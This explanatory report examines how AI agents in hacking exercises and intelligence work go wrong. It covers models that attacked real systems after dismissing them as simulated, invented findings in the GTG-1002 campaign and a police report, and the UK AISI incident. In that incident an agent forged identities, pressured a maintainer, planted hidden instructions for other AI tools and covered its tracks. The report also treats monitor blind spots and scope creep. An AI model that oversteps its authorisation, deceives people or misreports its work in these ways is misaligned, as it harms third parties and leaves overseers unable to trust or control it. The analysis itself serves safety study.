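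| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the business was real, so more proof made no difference. It lacked a reason to consider permission. The results for Mythos 5 are more troubling. The technical signs raised the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, yet it went ahead about as often as before. Even after the explicit statement, 22 per cent of reruns included a search for a simulated registry to use instead.

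Quite early in the original run, Mythos 5 went from making an honest mistake to disregarding evidence. At its 81st action it wrote that PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". At its next action it reasoned that publishing there would be a real attack and unacceptable, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It then looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which a capture-the-flag exercise is unlikely to require, and mistook the security firms' scanners for scripted characters.

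Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the history. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way in about 1 per cent of its actions.

Bayes' rule shows roughly how much evidence should have changed the model's conclusion. Suppose a model begins 99 per cent sure that its instructions are true, and each new sign is three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs multiply the odds that the internet is real by 3⁵, or 243, raising them from 1:99 to about 2.5:1. These figures are illustrative, and real signs overlap, since one good simulation would produce many of them together. If the model supposes that the simulation is a perfect copy of the internet, every sign is equally likely in both cases and no observation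 can change its conclusion. But that theory was improbable from the start, because few testers would build a working copy of the whole internet for one exercise.

The case for an honest mistake is stronger for the internal research model, because it ran tests and some of the results suggested a simulation, such as implausibly fast replies. Even so, it counted 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas a separate copy, shown the same items one at a time, counted 66 per cent. It may also have stopped by luck. When Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If every further ten actions gave it another 5.5 per cent chance, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping, but if its decisions depend on one another, it might never stop.

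The early Opus 4.6 considered whether a machine might belong to an unrelated party in only about 1 per cent of its reasoning passages, and it questioned whether it had permission in none of them. It did repeatedly try to quit, which counts in its favour.

It is uncertain whether any of these models knew better, but the record fits biased reasoning more closely than lying. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when Anthropic described the question as a private note, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Anthropic's tool for reading a model's internal activity also found signs that the internet was real in 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called it simulated. Because the tool can produce false details, Anthropic gives this little weight, and the company found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

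### Operational failure or misaligned models?

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. It also saw a hopeful pattern in that only the newest of the three models stopped.

By 31 August, Anthropic was also blaming two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It acknowledged that the shared company name and the false statement about the internet had contributed. In September it withdrew its July claims about what the models believed, because those claims had relied on the models' own accounts. The rerun results also undercut the hopeful pattern.

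Outside commentators drew different lessons. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats the September document as a correction and describes the exercises' shared conditions as design decisions. That is fair for the missing limits and filters, but the open connection was an accident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one contractor built all the exercises, and attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate models.

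The Next Web is right about the immediate cause, because a closed connection would have prevented all of the harm. But the environment doesn't explain everything, because models behaved differently in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, against 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. A model that dismissed its surroundings as simulated in these runs was right, and the absolute rates are probably too high because the AI system running the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

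Training may explain part of the difference. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one. The company also trained the final version of Mythos 5 without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff had found the version without them easier to use. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake, although it has not found a single root cause.

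All of this comes from Anthropic, which made the models. In September the company announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR had apparently published no findings on them by early December. Its two autumn reports on Anthropic deal with other questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies solely on the company's August risk report, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research.

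### A shared name and a false premise

Opus 4.7 relied on a matching name and a working connection, neither of which could identify its target. People who invent companies for exercises choose plausible names, which real companies may already use. The working connection was even weaker evidence, because the model had internet access and could reach any public website. It looked like strong evidence only because the instructions had said there was no internet access. To tell the fictional company from the real one, the model needed something unique to the assigned target, such as an address supplied by the operator.

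Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to be open, the first wording still applies, whereas an agent given the second would interpret everything it sees next on the false assumption that it is offline.

Correcting an agent once may not be enough. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent's false belief can also mislead the system monitoring it. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about 50 per cent when it saw only the actions and their results.

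In intelligence work such an error could be harder to recognise. Suppose an AI agent is told that an arms dealer runs a front company from a certain office, but the dealer has left and a medical charity with a similar name has moved in. In the charity's correspondence, the agent finds orders for bandages, volunteers' rotas and letters to donors. Both a real charity and a careful front would have these. The agent could dismiss evidence that the charity is real as part of a cover story, just as Mythos 5 explained away contrary evidence as part of a simulation. A cover story is the more plausible explanation, because some charities really are fronts. No public case shows an intelligence service's AI agent making this mistake.

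### Why six in 141,006 is not a failure rate

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The wider search found seven in 481 million, or about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell almost 3,000-fold, mainly because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, many from tasks in which nobody had asked the model to attack anything.

Neither total is a count of the most relevant runs, those in which a model had an open connection, could not complete its exercise and came across a real system. The rates are far higher under conditions closer to these, at 82 per cent for Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise and 9 of 43 runs in a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately allowed internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The six runs are also not independent, because four involved the same exercise and the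 same unlucky choice of name.

Outside the exercises, few customers ask an agent for a cyberattack, and the filters on Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, would have blocked the three incidents found in July. An intelligence service's hacking agent would presumably run without such filters, on the real internet, with instructions to break into something. It would have less reason to treat its surroundings as simulated, but it could still confuse two organisations with the same name. Nobody has published how often that happens.

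## Presenting invented findings as fact

An AI agent can have the right target and still report things it never found or did. Such fabricated reporting takes five main forms, and the agent profiling Lena Maric, the buyer at the shipbuilder Norvik, could produce all of them. It might invent an event, such as a speech she gave at a trade fair that never took place. It might invent a source by quoting a magazine article that nobody wrote. It might claim to have done something it didn't do, such as searching court records it never opened. It might overstate a finding by reporting that Maric is deep in debt when it found only one late payment. Or it might present public information as a discovery, for example by calling her job title a secret it had uncovered when Norvik prints it on its own website.

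Overstated findings and public information presented as secret are often harder to catch than pure inventions, because anyone who checks them will find a real record. Maric did make a late payment, but the agent exaggerated her debt. Norvik's job title is correct, but the agent falsely suggested that Norvik was hiding it. A service misled in this way might offer Maric money that she doesn't need, or believe that its agent has reached private files when it has only read a website.

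### Human sources who fabricate with AI

Intelligence services have always had to deal with human sources who make things up. Their false reports can look the same as an AI agent's, but the causes differ. Mulligan lists several reasons a source might fabricate: he has lost his access, fears the service will drop him, wants more money or secretly works for the other side. A case officer can look for signs of these, such as reports that become more exciting just after the source is transferred to a dull department.

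Agents tend to invent findings where their evidence runs out, not to protect a salary, so the useful questions are which records the agent opened, which searches failed, and which statements have no evidence behind them. Unlike a human fabricator, who has to keep a story straight from one meeting to the next, an agent may invent something different when it runs the same task again, which would expose the first invention. However, two runs of the same model can also make the same mistake.

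AI also makes it easier for human sources to lie. Few people have the storytelling skill to maintain a false persona, supply false reports regularly and pass an intelligence service's vetting, but Mulligan argues that language models make all three easier. He worries about both existing sources and newcomers, such as a ministry employee with an impressive title, no real access and a wish for extra income. Convincing fake photographs and documents used to require help from an intelligence agency, but anyone can now generate them. Mulligan writes only that sources "may already be" doing this and describes no actual case.

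One report can contain both a source's lie and an AI agent's hallucination. Suppose a clerk at Norvik sells a case officer a false, AI-written account of a secret contract. The service's own AI agent summarises it and adds that customs data confirms the shipment, though it never opened the customs data. The invented confirmation makes the clerk's lie more credible.

Someone inside an organisation can also use AI to fabricate evidence. British police are investigating an officer for allegedly using AI to produce fake evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Officer Accused Of Using AI To Create Fake Evidence* (2026). If the allegation is true, this was misuse rather than hallucination.

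### Claude's false findings in the GTG-1002 campaign

The clearest public example from espionage is the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic discovered in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by intelligence value.

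Anthropic found that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" when attackers used it in cyberattacks. Claude claimed to have obtained credentials, such as passwords, that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

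Claude may have made up the passwords that didn't work, or it may have copied real ones that had expired or belonged to another system, which would make them overstated findings rather than invented ones. Anthropic did not say which. Its description of the attack's six phases includes no example of a false finding, and it did not give a rate, so "frequently" could mean one claim in three or one in thirty.

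The attackers could test some of Claude's claims much more easily than others. A false password, for example, would fail at the first login. In Anthropic's example of a database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours, then a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing its findings and choosing what to take. A reviewer relying on Claude's summary would struggle to notice in that time that Claude had overrated a document. Claude also wrote the records that let different operators take over the work, so an undetected error could have reached people who had never seen the original results.

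Several security experts doubted Anthropic's account of the campaign. Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* complained that the account gave defenders no indicators of compromise, the technical traces they could use to recognise the same attackers. The researcher Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, and added that the techniques were all standard. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared such indicators privately.

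Klein also qualified the claim of autonomy. People had done what he called the hardest part, building the software that directed Claude, and a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before the next step began. He estimated that without Claude the campaign would have needed a team of about ten.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote that outsiders still didn't know where the model had hallucinated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable its output was. The criticism doesn't refute the basic finding, since Anthropic had little to gain by inventing a flaw in its own product, but nobody outside the company can measure how serious the flaw was.

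CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches, but the company had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods, lists what Claude did in the campaign but not its false findings. The omission is natural in a catalogue of techniques, but it could lead readers to overestimate the agent.

### Whether false findings still hinder attackers

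Later evidence suggests that attackers have learned to guard against invented findings. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group of Russian-speaking criminals had its agents' findings retested for working access before adding them to a report. A French-speaking activist assigned agents to vet findings from different AI models. A Chinese-speaking espionage group instructed the agents looking for software flaws to require evidence.

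Some of these operations ran for hours or days with very little supervision, so false findings evidently did not prevent long autonomous runs, though people still reviewed the results. Anthropic does not mention hallucination in its account of the cyber operations, so it is unclear whether the models invented less or the attackers caught more. The operations used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the company's most capable ones.

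The Chinese-speaking group also did work closer to ordinary intelligence reporting. Thirteen agents collected public material on a schedule, including US military and government documents. Another program summarised and scored this material in the style of intelligence reports and sent the digests to a portal. A claim about a navy's intentions cannot be tested as directly as a stolen password, which a hacker can try on an account. Anthropic did not report how accurate the digests were or whether anyone checked them.

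### The football match that never took place

West Midlands Police, in England, used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for a search. Copilot was not acting as an autonomous agent, but the case is unusually well documented and shows how an invented fact can enter an official assessment.

On 6 November 2025 the Birmingham football club Aston Villa was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October, after hearing from the police, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council advised giving the Israeli club's fans no tickets. This advice drew heavy criticism, so the group arranged to reconsider it on 24 October and asked the police for a written report. That report mentioned a match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United on 9 November 2023, which never happened.

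Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the report for the Home Secretary. His *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight errors in the report. All but the match with West Ham concern Maccabi's visit to Amsterdam in November 2024 to play Ajax. The last column of the table classifies the errors.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found | Kind of error |
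|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in 2023 | No such match | Invented event |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police deployed 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 for a match in Paris | Probably two events confused |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | Several sources run together and stated as fact | Overstated finding |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Overstated finding |
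| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one flag pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Overstated finding |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver | Overstated finding |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group | Roles reversed |
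| Several police officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing | Overstated finding |

Cooke linked only the West Ham match to AI. A police interviewee told his inspectors that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke attributed the assessment's general slant to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes.

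A month later, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) attributed more of the errors to AI, citing confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee did not specify which claims, so its report does not show how many of the errors in the table came from AI.

The invented match cannot have caused the original advice to exclude the fans, because the police put it in a report written about a week later. But AI may still have influenced the advice. On 10 October the police had sent the group's chair a letter with questionable claims about Amsterdam, and the Home Affairs Committee found that some of them came from an AI search. Cooke reviewed a recording of the 16 October briefing and found that officers did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies, though he assumed that the commanders had them in mind. The police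 had other reasons for concern, including expected protests and threats against the visiting fans.

In August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) wrote that the 24 October briefing "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but the original decision came before that briefing. The statement would fit the dates if the IOPC meant the decision to keep the ban after the second meeting.

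The claim's origin was lost as it passed through the force. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the West Ham match came from "social media scraping". In January he said that it came from a Google search and that his force did not use AI. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about the use of Copilot, although others in the force knew by then. The committee also saw evidence that this use was unauthorised.

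Cooke found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence department, whose commander took no part in preparing the report. The IOPC is investigating several people, including a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings. Officers' use of Copilot was still suspended in March 2026, according to Police Oracle's *Police chief ‘absolutely determined’ to learn lessons from Maccabi away fans ban* (2026). In September the inspectorate recommended stricter checks on AI-assisted intelligence across all forces, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

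### Why training and scoring reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known explanation of why models invent facts. The explanation covers both how models learn from text and how developers test them.

A language model first learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help it work out a new one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate in writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate in the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is true, apart from some correction terms. This leads to a rule of thumb for arbitrary facts. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this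 first stage, even if the text contains no mistakes.

The people who interest an intelligence service are often as obscure as those birthdays. A minister appears in thousands of documents, while a shipyard's buyer may appear in one or two. An agent can look her up, but if the search fails, it has only what it learned in training, which is least reliable for facts that appear so rarely.

Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. Developers who select models by these scores will end up with models that guess.

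Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. For a model with a probability *p* of being right, the average score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer loses nine points. On average, answering with 95 per cent confidence gains 0.5 points, and answering with 10 per cent confidence loses eight.

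Results from two OpenAI models illustrate the incentive to guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 1 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and abstained on 52 per cent. The usual scoring counts only correct answers, which puts o4-mini slightly ahead. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −51 and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4.

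Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied in *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025) that the public would not accept the remedy. He argued that users would go elsewhere if they received "I don't know" to perhaps 30 per cent of their questions, and that measuring uncertainty properly requires more computing. He accepted that the extra computing makes sense where mistakes have serious consequences. Intelligence work seems to be such a field, but an intelligence service that buys a commercial model gets one trained mainly for other customers.

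The theory also explains an invented birthday or football match better than it explains an agent's false claim to have opened a register. Whether the agent opened the register is not a rare fact from the training text, and the log of the run often records it.

### Lost context, failed tools and pressure to finish

An agent may no longer be working from the full log. Long tasks can produce more text than a model can read at once, so the software often replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary shortens "one anonymous post places Maric at the fair" to "Maric attended the fair", every later step starts from the stronger claim.

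Transluce, a US research laboratory, found in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 repeatedly claimed to have run computer code, although it had no tool for doing so in these tests. In one conversation it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because the model's earlier reasoning was removed from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asked how o3 had reached an answer, it no longer had that information and produced a plausible story instead. Transluce could not confirm this hypothesis because it lacked the necessary access to the model's training.

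A failed tool leaves a similar gap. In the Maric example, the company register failed to load, and a report saying "register unavailable" would have looked unfinished. If the people or programs that score a model in training see only the final report, they may score one with a confident entry higher. Training will then favour models that invent an entry when a tool fails.

OpenAI tested this kind of pressure by giving models programming tasks with an impossible element, such as a missing tool. According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 responded deceptively in about 47 per cent of cases and GPT-5 with extended reasoning in about 17 per cent. When OpenAI removed the pictures from questions about scientific charts, o3 still gave confident answers about 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5. OpenAI calls these failures deception, though some may have been honest errors.

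The drop between the two models suggests that training can reduce the problem considerably, but training might also make it worse. Mythos 5, for example, went through its final training without some of the tasks that reward a model for accepting that something can't be done, and a model that seldom accepts failure might be more likely to falsely report success.

### How often models invent things

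There is no single hallucination rate, because tests count different things. Some count wrong answers, some count answers with at least one fault, and others count individual statements that their sources do not support. The main published figures from 2025 range from about 2 per cent to well over half.

OpenAI's results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures that models answer from memory, are the most relevant to profiling. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini, against 16 per cent for the older o1. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so produces more correct ones as well as more false ones. Although o3 is better at reasoning than o1, it was less reliable on questions about people, at least without a search engine.

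Search helps, but it introduces its own errors. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC asked journalists from 22 public broadcasters to assess about 3,000 answers to news questions from the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was seriously flawed in 31 per cent, and 20 per cent contained major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information. The 20 per cent figure overstates how often the assistants invented details, because it also counts outdated information.

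Research tools that write long, cited reports come closer to an intelligence agent. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2025) split the answers of such tools and of AI search engines into separate statements and checked whether the cited pages supported them. Citation accuracy ranged from 40 to 80 per cent, depending on the system. A statement with a bad citation may still be true, but an official who looked up the source cited in an intelligence report would find nothing there to support it.

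The lowest figures come from ordinary use. OpenAI sampled real ChatGPT conversations and found deceptive responses in 4.8 per cent of conversations with o3 and 2.1 per cent with GPT-5's reasoning model. Most everyday requests do not involve broken tools or obscure people, so an agent investigating a secretive company would probably give deceptive responses more often.

A model that knows more is not necessarily more willing to abstain. AA-Omniscience, a test that the firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2025, subtracts points for wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first, answering just over half of the questions correctly. On the remaining questions, it gave a wrong answer 88 per cent of the time instead of declining. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less knowledgeable model, gave a wrong answer on 26 per cent of the questions it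 did not get right.

Developers have since released several generations of models. The 2025 figures are a poor guide to how often these invent findings, since o3 did worse than its predecessor on PersonQA and GPT-5 was far better than o3 at admitting that a picture was missing. None of the tests involved intelligence work, so an intelligence service would have to measure its own agent on its own kind of task, including runs in which a database is unavailable.

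### What a 2 per cent rate does to a long report

Even a low rate of invention matters in a long report. Suppose that each claim has a 2 per cent chance of being invented, independently of the others. A report of 200 claims would contain four inventions on average, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Even a report of 35 claims would have about an even chance of containing one. To be 95 per cent sure that none of the 200 claims was invented, a service would need a rate of about one in 3,900.

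The weakest assumption here is that the claims are independent, because they often share an origin. If the agent invents a trade fair, it may also invent Maric's speech there, the people she met and the hotel where she stayed. In the table, the rate is still 2 per cent and the report still has 200 claims, but the claims come in groups that are either all sound or all invented.

| Claims in each group | Average inventions per report | Chance of at least one | Average number in reports that have any |
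|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 4 | 98% | 4 |
| 10 | 4 | 33% | 12 |
| 50 | 4 | 8% | 52 |
| 200 | 4 | 2% | 200 |

The average stays at four however the inventions are grouped. Larger groups leave more reports entirely clean but make the bad ones much worse. If an agent's inventions come in groups of 50, there is about a 20 per cent chance that 20 reports will contain none, so an operator who has read 20 clean reports has learned rather little.

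The rate of invention can also vary between runs. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of claims are invented in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth an important database fails and the share rises to 15.5 per cent. The overall rate is still 2 per cent. A normal run produces one invented claim on average, while a run with the database failure produces 31. About a third of all reports contain no invented claims. In this case, knowing that the database failed would be far more useful to the operator than knowing the average rate.

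Dependence between claims also weakens corroboration, the practice of trusting a claim more because others agree with it. If three claims each have an independent 2 per cent chance of being invented, the chance that all three are invented is one in 125,000. If the agent invents either all three or none, the chance is one in 50. The speech, the meetings and the hotel would all seem to confirm that Maric went to the fair, although the agent had made up all three to fit that claim.

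## Going beyond the authorised task

An AI agent can have the right target and report truthfully but still do something that nobody authorised. Suppose an intelligence service asks an agent what a foreign ministry plans to buy next year, and the agent logs in to an official's email account and returns a correct list. The service has broken into a foreign government's computer, although nobody at the service decided to do so.

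This is scope creep rather than sabotage or misuse, because the agent was still pursuing its assigned goal and the operator never ordered a break-in.

### What an authorisation covers

An authorisation specifies the targets, methods, places and period it covers. A service might let an agent collect documents about a ministry's shipping department from public websites, using computers in the service's own country, until the end of June. The agent would exceed that authorisation if it profiled the minister's daughter (target), wrote to a clerk (method), worked through a rented server in the ministry's country (place) or kept checking the websites in July (period). Place is easy to forget because software has no obvious location, but the law that governs a search often depends on where the computers and people are.

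Limits on an agent's targets, methods, places and periods have to be read together. An agent might have permission to guess passwords on a practice server and to read the ministry's website. Neither permission lets it guess the ministry's passwords, but a careless list of allowed methods and targets would include both "guess passwords" and "the ministry" without showing that the two can't be combined. Three targets, four methods, two places and two periods make 48 combinations, of which the operator may have meant to allow only ten.

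### Drift and knowing breach

An agent with vague instructions can gradually drift beyond its task. An agent researching a ministry may go from the organisation chart to the staff's public profiles, then to their relatives' photographs, then to a closed discussion group that some of them belong to. Each step follows from the one before, and none crosses a stated limit. A supervisor would probably refuse the last step if the agent proposed it at the outset.

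Agents also drift in their methods. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, reconstruct what looks like an agent's search for Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March 2026. The agent tried increasingly elaborate methods, starting with a plain request for the data and then a text-conversion service. When both failed, it turned to a custom program.

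A breach is knowing if the operator has stated a limit, the limit is still in the agent's context, and the agent understands that it applies. A log can show the first two but not the third. An agent breaks a limit unknowingly if it lost the instruction when its software shortened the history, or if it mistook a real company's system for part of an exercise. Clearer tasking should reduce drift and honest mistakes, but it will do much less to stop an agent from breaking limits it has understood.

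Asking the agent afterwards does not settle which kind of failure occurred. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, questioned models that had broken the rules of its hacking tests. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged an action, they often said it was allowed, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules.

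### "Find out all you can about this ministry"

An officer who gives an agent only this instruction has clearly authorised it to read the ministry's public pages, but probably not to copy the entire website so fast that the site slows down for other visitors.

An agent that opens an account under a false name, even just to get a free newsletter, makes a false statement to the website's owner, usually breaks the site's terms of use, and creates an identity that the intelligence service must then manage. Some intelligence officers may have permission to use false identities online, but that permission would come from their own authorisation, and an agent can't acquire it from a colleague's request for research.

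An agent that writes to an employee has moved from research to contact, and it cannot undo the message once the employee has read it. Giving its operator's real name reveals the service's interest, while giving a false one deceives a person who may come to trust the agent. In Britain, covertly using such a relationship to obtain information would fall under the rules on human sources.

Guessing a password is an attempt to enter someone else's system even if every guess is wrong, and doing so without lawful authority is a crime in most countries. The instruction does not mention entering computers.

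An agent with only this instruction may therefore read public pages but go no further. If it sought covert access, it would be making decisions that the officer has not yet made about what to access, by what means and at what risk. This limit applies even though the officer may have wanted covert access, and even though an agent that stops at public pages may be of little use to a service that exists to learn what ministries do not publish.

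### Whether silence permits a method

An agent that treated every unmentioned method as forbidden could not begin, because the officer did not mention search engines or translation either. But if the agent were free to use any method not mentioned, the operator would have to list every objectionable one in advance, which nobody can do.

A workable rule is that an agent may take a step outside its instructions only if the operator would approve it if asked and has the power to approve it. Using a translation program meets both conditions. An eager officer might approve guessing a ministry's password, but the agent still shouldn't do it unless the law and the officer's superiors have given the officer the power to approve an intrusion.

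Uncertainty about the answer is a reason to ask, and the cost of a mistake determines how much certainty the agent needs. Let *c* be the cost of stopping to ask and *L* the cost of using a method that turns out to be forbidden. An agent that acts without asking, when the chance that the method is permitted is *p*, risks an average loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. It should therefore go ahead only if

*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

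Suppose that asking for permission delays the work by an hour, and that an unauthorised message to an employee would take 1,000 hours to put right. The agent should then be more than 99.9 per cent sure that the message is authorised before sending it without asking. If unauthorised use of a method would take no more than an hour to put right, the threshold falls to zero and the agent should carry on without asking.

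Instructions that don't set limits are more dangerous in espionage and hacking than in most work, because deception and intrusion are ordinary methods there. An accountant's agent told to "get the figures" has little reason to think it should break into a bank. An agent working for an intelligence service or taking a hacking test can more plausibly assume that its operator expects deception or intrusion.

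### The UK AI Security Institute incident

AISI's own instructions left similar gaps. In July 2026, it had agents try to break into simulated networks to find protected data, with 122 runs across two versions of the exercise and seven models. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* notes that the prompt identified which networks were in and out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the public internet or explicitly prohibit social engineering (manipulating people).

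On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
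| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. The count of 19 actions is less informative, because it depends on how one divides up a continuous effort, and most of them were part of a single line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent.

That agent searched GitHub, a public platform where programmers share code, for words related to the exercise's theme. It found a real project that it apparently mistook for part of the task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. To get the change accepted, it invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. It also sent messages and files to real people, some with harmful contents, and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools.

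When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. According to a summary of its reasoning in AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay a supportive comment from its second identity "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

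The maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. The 43 runs behind the 21 per cent figure were therefore not independent.

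AISI gives several explanations. The agents were persistent, and they began to deceive without being told to as they looked for a way to finish a difficult task. In some runs, the task was set up incorrectly. Chaos Labs describes a configuration error that marked the intended entry point as out of scope, which would have led the agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI had also deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and the runs had no purpose-built monitoring.

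AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or to limit their internet use. It writes that it had not previously been clear that such instructions were needed for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds that the technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that AISI had switched off some of the developers' safeguards.

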